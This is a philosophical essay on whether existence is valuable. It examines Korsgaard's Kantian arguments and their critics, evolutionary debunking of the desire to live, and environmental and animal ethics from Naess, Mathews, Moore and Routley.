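Korsgaard no longer relies on the general principle in step 4. She now starts from what it means to value something, which differs from one kind of thing to another. We can value poetry by reading it, by preserving great poems or even by writing scathing reviews of bad ones. We normally value people by treating their interests or choices as important. When Priya practises the cello simply because it matters to her, she is treating her own interests as important. So, Korsgaard argues, Priya already values herself, and we don't need a principle about the sources of value to show that she does.

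The examples of the manure and the blue paint don't count against this version. But it works only if Priya pursues her ends because they are *hers*, and she may be thinking only about the music. Ridge describes a hedonistic utilitarian who values nothing but pleasure and values himself only as someone who can increase the amount of it. He values even his own breakfast only because it keeps him able to do this. Such a person is possible, so choosing ends doesn't force us to value ourselves for our own sake. Unlike him, most of us treat our own toothaches as worth curing without asking whether the cure would serve a larger purpose, and for us Korsgaard's description seems about right.

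Even if we value ourselves in this way, that may not give us a reason to stay alive. Korsgaard distinguishes two ways of valuing our rational nature. We might treat it as a valuable property, like intelligence, which people develop by solving problems and protect by avoiding drugs that damage the brain. Or we might treat it as giving us a standing, as citizenship gives people a right to vote. If our rational nature is a valuable property, suicide looks like throwing it away. But if it gives us a standing, Korsgaard sees no obvious reason why a person couldn't use that standing to choose her own death, provided that she breaches no other duty.

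Korsgaard thinks Kant's argument concerns standing, and she doesn't defend his ban on suicide. She keeps his other duties to oneself by suggesting that we should value the role our standing gives us. On this view, people should develop their talents and avoid drinking too much, just as good citizens inform themselves and don't vote drunk. But a citizen can take voting seriously for years and then emigrate. Valuing the role is a reason to perform it well, and we would need a further argument to show that one must keep it for as long as possible.

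Langton found another puzzle in Korsgaard's view. On this view, people have intrinsic value because someone confers value on them. But intrinsic value depends on nothing else, so it is unclear how it could be conferred. Erkan adopts a solution that Langton herself suggests. When a person values herself, the valuing is a relation within her, so her value can be both conferred and intrinsic. Erkan adds that we act for reasons that belong to roles such as parent or teacher, and in doing so we treat ourselves as having the authority to decide. Other people recognise these reasons and share many of them, and Erkan thinks this is how values become objective.

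This may solve Langton's puzzle, but it doesn't answer Sangiovanni. Someone can treat herself as having the authority to run her own life without thinking it good that she exists. Erkan also discusses a woman with lasting depression who values nothing, including herself. On Korsgaard's theory, nothing is valuable for her. Erkan accepts that such a person would not violate her autonomy by taking her own life, because she would not be going against any value she still held.

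Friends of a depressed woman who has stopped valuing herself would say that she is wrong and is worth a great deal. If her value depended on her own valuing, they could only mean that *they* value her. On Velleman's view, she has a worth that her depression prevents her from seeing, which seems much closer to what her friends mean. A theory that begins with her own valuing is weakest when she has stopped valuing herself, which is when her reasons for doing so are most important.

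### From myself to others like me

Aristotle extends the value of one's own existence to other people through friendship. He argues that a good person relates to his friend as he does to himself, because a friend is "another self". His friend's existence is therefore almost as desirable to him as his own. This is a reason to value a few virtuous friends one knows well, and it doesn't apply to strangers.

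*The Fundamentals of Cogitism*, an essay posted on the forum The Motte, argues from the value of oneself to the value of everyone. Following Descartes, it begins with the certainty that "I exist", and then assumes that the self has value. It infers that there must be other selves because other people have similar bodies and express similar emotions. Denying that they have value, it argues, would call into question how we assigned value to ourselves. It concludes that we should preserve and enhance the stability and coherence of all "sapient consciousness".

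The premise that the self has value can mean two things. If it means that selves are valuable because they are selves, then other selves are valuable too, but this assumes the conclusion. If it means only that I value *my* self, I can value no one else's without contradicting myself. In response to readers' objections, *The Fundamentals of Cogitism* agrees that the value of the self is a presupposition and doesn't follow from its existence. So there is no earlier argument for my own value that I would undermine by denying yours.

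Korsgaard's argument faces the same difficulty. Ridge grants for the sake of argument that each of us must regard our own rational nature as good. It might still be good only in relation to the person who has it, so that mine is good for me and yours is good for you. Everyone would then be following the same principle without having to care about anyone else.

Korsgaard once replied that reasons must be things we can communicate and therefore share. The mountain climber can make us understand why she climbs. But understanding a reason is different from having it. Ridge points out that I can understand the climber's reasons perfectly, and even expect to act on similar ones in her place, without having any reason to help her up the mountain.

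Korsgaard's more recent reply is based on standing. If I say that I may vote because I am a citizen, and you are a citizen too, I can't deny that you may vote. Similarly, if my rational nature entitles me to decide that my ends are good, yours must entitle you to do the same. Standing differs in this way from a valuable property such as intelligence, because someone who values his own intelligence may not care about anyone else's. Korsgaard isn't sure even of that, and mentions Sir Walter Elliot in Jane Austen's *Persuasion*, whose vanity about his looks makes him notice and admire good looks in others.

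The comparison with voting is convincing up to a point, but a vote has authority over other people because citizens already share institutions that grant it. An egoist can say that his rational nature entitles him only to decide what *he* will pursue. He can admit that yours entitles you to do the same, and still ignore your ends. Paul Guyer, whom Erkan also discusses, similarly objects that Korsgaard has not shown why a person who creates values must respect the values that others create, unless she builds morality into the idea of rational agency from the beginning.

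An argument against egoism could start from what the egoist demands of others. Sangiovanni describes some Kantians as starting from the fact that people justify themselves to one another, which presupposes that those they address have equal authority. Suppose a man is furious that his neighbour has been reading his letters. Besides wishing she would stop, he thinks his interests gave her a reason not to read them. If nothing relevant distinguishes them, he has to admit that her interests give him reasons too.

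This argument seems better than the one from merely having ends, because it begins with a claim about what other people should do. It has no hold on someone who never thinks that others owe him anything, but there must be very few people like that. It supports taking other people's interests and choices seriously. If the neighbour wants to go on living, the man has a reason not to kill her and perhaps a reason to save her. It gives him no reason to think that the world would be better with more neighbours in it. (Korsgaard thinks that we also claim importance for our interests simply as beings for whom things can be good or bad, which would extend the argument to animals.)

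### What natural selection would lead us to believe

Almost everyone wants to go on living. Aristotle took this as a sign that life is good, and many people find it obvious that their own existence is worth something. But animals that tried to stay alive generally left more descendants than those that didn't, so we would expect to be attached to our own existence whether or not it was good. If we would believe our existence was good in either case, our belief is poor evidence that it is.

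In 2006, the philosopher Sharon Street made a general argument of this kind against moral realists, who think that some things are good independently of anyone's attitudes. She asks how facts about what is good are related to the evolutionary forces that shaped our values. If they are unrelated, it would be a remarkable coincidence if our values were correct. Realists could say instead that our ancestors survived because they could detect what was good. But there is a simpler biological explanation. A creature disposed to run from predators will tend to survive, and it doesn't need to know that its survival is good.

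Thomas Metzinger, who ran the pilot study of students' experiences, is similarly suspicious of how we value life. He thinks humans have an "existence bias", a deep drive to keep existing that distorts our judgement of whether existence is good for us. He imagines that a benevolent superintelligence without this bias might conclude that it would be better for future self-conscious beings never to exist, and that we would find this conclusion very hard to take seriously.

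These arguments don't show that existence is bad or even neutral. If a gauge is stuck at 20 degrees, the temperature may still be 20 degrees, but we have to find out some other way. Metzinger's superintelligence needs a separate argument that the suffering in our lives outweighs the rest. Without one, the bias gives us equal reason to distrust our confidence and to look for better evidence, which might favour existence.

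The suspicion counts heavily against relying on the near-universal desire to live, but less directly against Kriegel's cases, in which people would rather have an unpleasant conscious life than become zombies. A zombie's body survives and could have just as many children, so natural selection would not directly favour a preference for consciousness over zombiehood. But perhaps we dread becoming zombies because we imagine it as dying, in which case the fear of death could be influencing us here too.

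One realist reply, developed by David Enoch, starts from the premise that survival is at least somewhat good. Natural selection pushes creatures towards valuing their survival, so if survival is good, it has pushed them towards a true belief, and no coincidence is needed. This is an ingenious defence of moral knowledge in general, but it can't help us decide whether existing is good in itself, because it assumes that survival is good. A hedonist could use a version of the reply in which survival is good only because most lives contain more pleasure than pain. Our attachment to life would then be fairly reliable, but it would give us no evidence about the value of a neutral life.

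Realists can also point out that natural selection gave us the ability to reason, and that we have used it to reach conclusions with no obvious survival value, including much of advanced mathematics. People do sometimes overcome their attachment to life, as when they refuse treatment that would only prolong their pain, or die for causes or strangers. But to correct a bias by reasoning, we need some evidence that doesn't come from the bias. We may have such evidence about pain, if Rachels is right that feeling severe pain is evidence that it is bad. Street would say that evolution also explains the judgement that pain is bad. Even so, someone in pain has evidence besides the judgement itself, and we have no such evidence that bare existence is good.

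Street concludes that value depends on the attitudes of valuing creatures, which is close to Korsgaard's view. On this view, evolution can't have led us away from independent facts about value, because there are none. Priya may learn that natural selection gave her much of her desire to live, but if she thinks it over and still values her life, she has a reason to preserve it.

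## Reasons for valuing other creatures and one's surroundings

If Priya is right to value her own life, she may have reason to value many other things too. Her surroundings keep her alive, and on some views they are part of what she is. Other animals may matter for the same reason she does. Nature might also be valuable whether or not anyone experiences it, in which case its value would be independent of hers.

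These four ideas often support the same conclusions, because most places are useful to someone. We can separate them by imagining a remote island that no self-aware being will ever visit or use, and where events affect no one elsewhere. Only some of the ideas give us a reason to protect it.

### Surroundings as a means to staying alive

Anyone with a reason to stay alive has a reason to protect the air, water and soil she needs. This argument justifies a lot of protection without any controversial claim about nature. In *Community and the Ecological Self*, the environmental philosopher Freya Mathews (1995) describes how liberal philosophers apply it to politics. They treat nature as a stock of resources and ask how one person's use of it harms other people. For example, they weigh a timber company's freedom to fell a forest against other people's freedom to walk there and the harm the mill's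 pollution does to residents downstream. They also consider effects on future people.

This protection lasts only as long as the usefulness does. If a marsh cleans a village's water and a filter would do it more cheaply, the villagers' survival gives them no reason to keep the marsh.

Mathews thinks we would be counting the wrong thing if we valued the marsh by the wishes of people who love it. Suppose five campaigners want to save a forest for the sake of its ten million creatures. A society that considers only human interests will count the five people's wishes but not the creatures' interests, and those wishes will usually look trivial beside the timber workers' livelihoods.

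Self-interest can justify a surprising amount of concern for other people. I might become poor or disabled, so it is prudent for me to want laws that protect poor and disabled people. Mathews points out that this reasoning doesn't extend to other species, because neither I nor my children can become non-human. It also gives us no reason to protect the island.

### Surroundings as part of oneself

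The Norwegian philosopher Arne Naess, who coined the term "deep ecology" in 1973, thought we underestimate how much the self includes. In *Self Realization*, Naess (1986) describes a person's "ecological self" as whatever that person identifies with. His standard example is a flea that jumped off a lemming and landed in acid under his microscope. It took many minutes to die, and he couldn't save it. He felt painful compassion, but he thinks this depended on something more basic, seeing himself in the flea. Otherwise, its struggle would have left him indifferent.

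Naess thinks people identify with more living things as they mature. Early in life, we stop wanting to eat a big cake alone because we share our family's joy and disappointment. A fully mature person would identify with all living things, sentient or not, and would protect them as readily as she protects herself. She wouldn't think of this as a duty or a sacrifice. Following Kant, Naess calls an act "beautiful" when someone does the right thing because she is inclined to. He thinks environmentalists should encourage such acts, since people will do only a limited amount out of duty.

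This may well be right about what motivates people. But "seeing myself in the flea" could mean that the flea is like me, because it too struggles against what is killing it, or that the flea is part of me. Naess's compassion requires only the likeness, and even seems to require that the flea is not him, since the flea was burning and he wasn't. If the likeness is what counts, the flea matters for the same reason Naess does, and we can explain this without treating the flea as part of anyone's self.

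Enlarging the self also has a drawback, because if I protect a river as part of myself, I still protect it for my own sake. *Environmental Ethics and Politics* (2010) adds a point associated with feminist critics such as Val Plumwood, that people are usually freer to do as they like with themselves than with others. I may cut my hair or tattoo my arm without asking anyone, so if the river is part of me, perhaps I may dam it too. These critics think the expanded self is human colonialism in disguise, because it doesn't recognise nature as something separate with purposes of its own.

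Naess could reply that as the self widens, the contrast between self and other gradually disappears, and selfishness with it. Conflicts of interest would remain, though. The flea feeds on the lemming, and if both are part of me, self-love gives me no reason to help one rather than the other.

Naess's view also gives no reason to value fleas or marshes to someone who feels nothing for them. Naess would say that this person has not matured. But identifying with a marsh counts as mature only if the marsh deserves it, and we need some other reason to think that it does.

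In *The Ecological Self*, Mathews looks for a reason to value other beings in the nature of the world itself. She combines Spinoza's idea that each thing strives to stay in existence with twentieth-century systems theory, and defines a self as a system that maintains itself. A heron maintains its body by catching and eating fish, unlike a boulder, which lasts only because nothing has broken it yet. Such a system has a purpose of its own, and Mathews thinks this gives it intrinsic value, whether or not it is conscious.

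She also thinks that selves depend on their relations to other things. A heron's long legs, for example, make sense only where there is shallow water. In her view, the whole universe is also a self, so the heron and Priya are both selves within a larger one. Mathews's later book *For Love of Matter* develops this idea into what *Minding (about) Matter* calls a "cosmic self", in which many smaller selves form.

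Mathews has a better answer than Naess to the charge of selfishness. On her account, a heron has value because of what it does for itself, not because somebody identifies with it. But if so, being part of a larger self adds nothing to that value. Belonging to it also does little to protect the heron, since the universe will go on maintaining itself whether or not we drain the marsh.

Self-maintenance may also be too common to have the importance Mathews gives it. A government department can recruit staff, defend its budget and outlive its purpose, but few people would think its survival good for its own sake. Mathews could say that the department's aims belong to its employees, much as Taylor said that a car's needs are ours. Ecosystems are harder for her to account for, because a pond that slowly fills with silt and becomes a meadow hasn't obviously failed at anything it was doing. If ponds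 don't maintain themselves, her account gives us reason to protect the creatures in a pond but not the pond itself.

### Other animals as ends in themselves

Korsgaard's regress argument was supposed to show that each of us must value our own rational nature. Korsgaard (2004), in *Fellow Creatures*, argues that we must value our animal nature as well, and therefore that of other animals. The argument has roughly these steps:

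1. When we pursue our ends, we treat what matters to us as worth pursuing because we matter.
2. Many of these ends, such as eating, playing and avoiding pain, are good for us as animals and not only as rational beings.
3. So what we value in ourselves includes our animal nature, the nature of a creature that experiences and pursues its own good.
4. Other animals have this nature too.
5. So we must treat their good as worth pursuing for its own sake.

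Korsgaard explains what it is for an animal to have its own good by comparing it with a car and a plant. Like Taylor, she thinks rust is bad for a car only because of what we want from the car, while drought is bad for the plant itself. An injury is bad for a fox in a further sense, because the fox feels it and tries to escape its cause. Korsgaard says such a creature "matters to itself", even if it has no concept of itself. She points out that some animals recognise themselves in mirrors, while others answer to a name or know their place in a group, and she doubts that we can draw a hard moral line among these abilities.

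Kant thought we could owe duties only to beings that can take part in making moral laws. Korsgaard replies that a law can protect someone who had no part in making it. Suppose only men can vote, and they pass a law that guarantees everyone free speech. A woman can appeal to this law against a man who tries to silence her. Similarly, moral laws can protect a fox even though only rational beings can make them.

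In *Korsgaard's Expanded Regress Argument*, the philosopher Samuel Kahn objects to the third step. He thinks we might value our animal nature only as the animal nature of *rational* beings. Someone who values it this way can object to his own pain and ignore a pig's pain without contradicting himself.

Korsgaard had already considered this possibility, and thinks that anyone who made such a claim would be lying or deceiving himself. She compares him to a white man who says that he values his freedom only as the freedom of a white man. If he turned out to be a black woman, he would hardly agree that his freedom didn't matter. She also uses a test that Allan Gibbard suggested to her, in which you are about to lose your reason and can decide now whether someone will torture you afterwards. She asks whether you could honestly say that the torture won't matter.

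Kahn thinks many people could. He teaches a similar case by Bernard Williams, in which someone will wipe your brain and then torture you. Only a handful of his students say they should be afraid. But the others may think they won't be the one who wakes up, which is a view about personal identity. I can be certain I'll never be a dog and still object to torturing one, so this view doesn't imply that pain is unimportant in a creature without reason.

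Fear wouldn't prove much either. Kahn observes that people care what happens to their own corpses without valuing corpses in general. Someone might likewise care about her body after her reason has gone because it used to be *hers*. So Gibbard's test doesn't settle the question either way.

Ordinary pain is a better test. Someone who wants her toothache to stop will say that it hurts, and is unlikely to add that it is hurting a rational being. This suggests that Korsgaard is right about how most of us value our freedom from pain. But Kahn needs only the possibility of valuing it more narrowly, as a rational being's freedom from pain, and he thinks our complacency about factory farms shows that many people do. That is weak evidence, because many people who eat bacon would be furious to see someone kick a dog. They seem to be inconsistent, as Korsgaard claims.

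Kahn's final objection is that the regress argument supports the narrower view. If the goodness of everything else depends on rational choice, then animal interests seem to have value only when they belong to rational beings. Korsgaard can give the same answer she gave Kant, that rational beings can confer value on more than themselves. She can't then argue that rational nature must be valuable because it is the source of value, but she has already given up that argument.

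Reviewing *Fellow Creatures*, in which Korsgaard later developed the argument, Andrew Chignell (2020) finds a related gap. Some things are good for his dog and some are good for him, but only he can treat his own good as something everyone has reason to respect. If treating it this way is what creates value, then a being's moral standing might depend on its ability to do so, as Kant thought. That ability explains who can make moral demands, but it is much harder to see why it should determine whose pain we may demand an end to.

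By Korsgaard's definition, a conscious machine would count as an animal if pleasant and unpleasant experiences guided it towards its own good. She makes this point in a passage from her book that readers discuss beneath Grunewald's (2021) *Interview with Christine M. Korsgaard*.

In *Précis of fellow creatures*, Korsgaard (2022) says that an animal's good is to function well, that this is essentially the same thing as its life, and so that "life itself is the good". This is narrower than the claim that existing is good by default, because an animal can be alive and function badly, like a fox with a broken back. A mind that only watches a grey field doesn't pursue anything, so it is doubtful that it has a good in her sense.

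In 2004 Korsgaard thought a richer sense of self might help explain why it is worse to mistreat a human being than another animal, if someone could work out the details. She now thinks it makes no sense to say that what is good for people matters more, because everything good is good *for* some creature and there is no neutral point of view from which to rank the creatures. If so, Priya's self-awareness lets her recognise the fox's claim without making her own stronger. Most people would still save a child before a fox, and Korsgaard needs to explain why they should.

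### A world that nobody sees

In the views discussed so far, value depends on somebody or something that has a good of its own. Moore thought that it needn't. Sidgwick had said that nobody would think it rational to produce beauty in nature that no human being could ever contemplate. In *Principia Ethica*, Moore responded by imagining two worlds that nobody ever sees. One contains mountains, rivers, sunsets and stars, combined as beautifully as possible, and the other is a heap of filth. He thought it would still be better for the beautiful world to exist.

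Later in the same book, Moore called this value negligible compared with the value of being aware of beauty, and by 1912 he doubted that anything without consciousness could be good in itself.

Timothy Sprigge, in *Is the esse of intrinsic value percipi?*, suggests that when Moore believed he was imagining an unseen world in his thought experiment, he was really imagining one that appears to somebody who enjoys its beauty. This is part of a broader argument for hedonism. Sprigge says that if something is good in itself, believing that it could exist must tend to make us want it to exist. He thinks that only pleasure attracts us in this way by its very nature, and that only pain similarly repels us. When he tries to think like people who find value outside experience, he notices that he is imagining things suffused with feeling.

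We can test this by removing from Moore's worlds everything that depends on an observer. The sunset still emits light of certain wavelengths, but it doesn't look red to anyone, and the filth doesn't disgust anyone. Two arrangements of matter remain, and it is hard to care which of them exists. This is good evidence that most of the beautiful world's appeal came from imagining a spectator in it.

It doesn't prove Moore wrong, though. We may have to imagine a landscape from some point of view, but the landscape we imagine doesn't have to contain a spectator. Otherwise we could never think about the earth before there was life on it. People also want things they know nobody will experience. A dying woman might want a cave full of crystals to stay intact even if no one ever finds it. Sprigge would have to say that she is secretly imagining the pleasure of seeing it.

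*The Early Development of Environmental Ethics* (2010) describes a thought experiment from 1973 by the Australian philosopher Richard Routley, later Richard Sylvan. In it, the last person alive after a catastrophe makes sure that all other living things die too. If only human interests matter, this "last man" does nothing wrong, since no human will be left to miss what he destroys. Most people think he does act wrongly. Routley called the view that only humans matter "human chauvinism" and compared it to blind loyalty to one's own class.

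The example is a strong objection to that view. But the last man kills animals as well as plants, so Korsgaard can object on the animals' behalf, and so can a hedonist if the animals would have enjoyed their lives. To test whether nature has value apart from anyone's experience, we have to suppose that the animals have already died out and that he burns down the last forest.

Many people will still feel that the last man behaves badly. Kant thought that loving beautiful things without wanting to use them helps us to love people, but this can't explain the feeling, because the last man has no people left to love. Korsgaard remarks that we tend to wince even when someone breaks a tool, and she is tempted to think that we might owe something to plants, and perhaps even to machines. A simpler explanation is that we dislike pointless destruction and the sort of person who enjoys it.

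We can check by taking the last man out of the story. Suppose lightning burns down the same forest a century after the last animal has died. If the loss of the forest was what troubled us, this fire should trouble us just as much. It will probably trouble most people much less, which suggests that they were mainly judging the man. Cohen's idea that we should keep existing valuable things doesn't help, because we would first have to know that the forest was valuable.

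### The island that nobody will use

Whether we have a reason to protect a remote island depends partly on what lives there. The table compares an island with a colony of gulls, one with only moss, and one with nothing but caves full of beautiful crystals.

| Reason for protecting it | Gulls | Only moss | Only crystals |
|---|---|---|---|
| It helps us survive | no | no | no |
| It is part of a wider self (Naess) | yes, for anyone who identifies with the gulls | yes, for anyone who identifies with the moss | perhaps |
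| It contains self-maintaining systems (Mathews) | yes | yes | only as part of the universe |
| It contains creatures that matter to themselves (Korsgaard) | yes | probably not, though she is tempted | no |
| It is valuable without an observer (Moore) | slightly, if it is beautiful | slightly, if it is beautiful | slightly |

The case for protecting the gulls is the strongest because it requires only that their good matters. Hedonists accept this for pleasure and pain, without Korsgaard's theory of where value comes from. The case for protecting the moss has to rely on Mathews's claim about self-maintenance, on the very small value Moore allows, or on someone's identifying with moss.

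There is also a more modest reason to leave the moss and the crystals alone. Korsgaard points out that Kant's theory allows us to value some things for their own sake even though they are not ends in themselves. If people alive today care about the island in this way, we have some reason to respect their wishes. But those wishes then have the same standing as the five campaigners' wishes, and the wages a mining company would pay could easily outweigh them.

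Korsgaard thinks we have no reason to preserve a species as such, but we do have a reason to preserve the communities on which individual animals depend. Suppose a species of gull stopped breeding. On her view, if the remaining gulls needed a larger flock to warn them of danger, we would have a reason to help them breed again. But once the last gull had died, we would have no reason to bring the species back.
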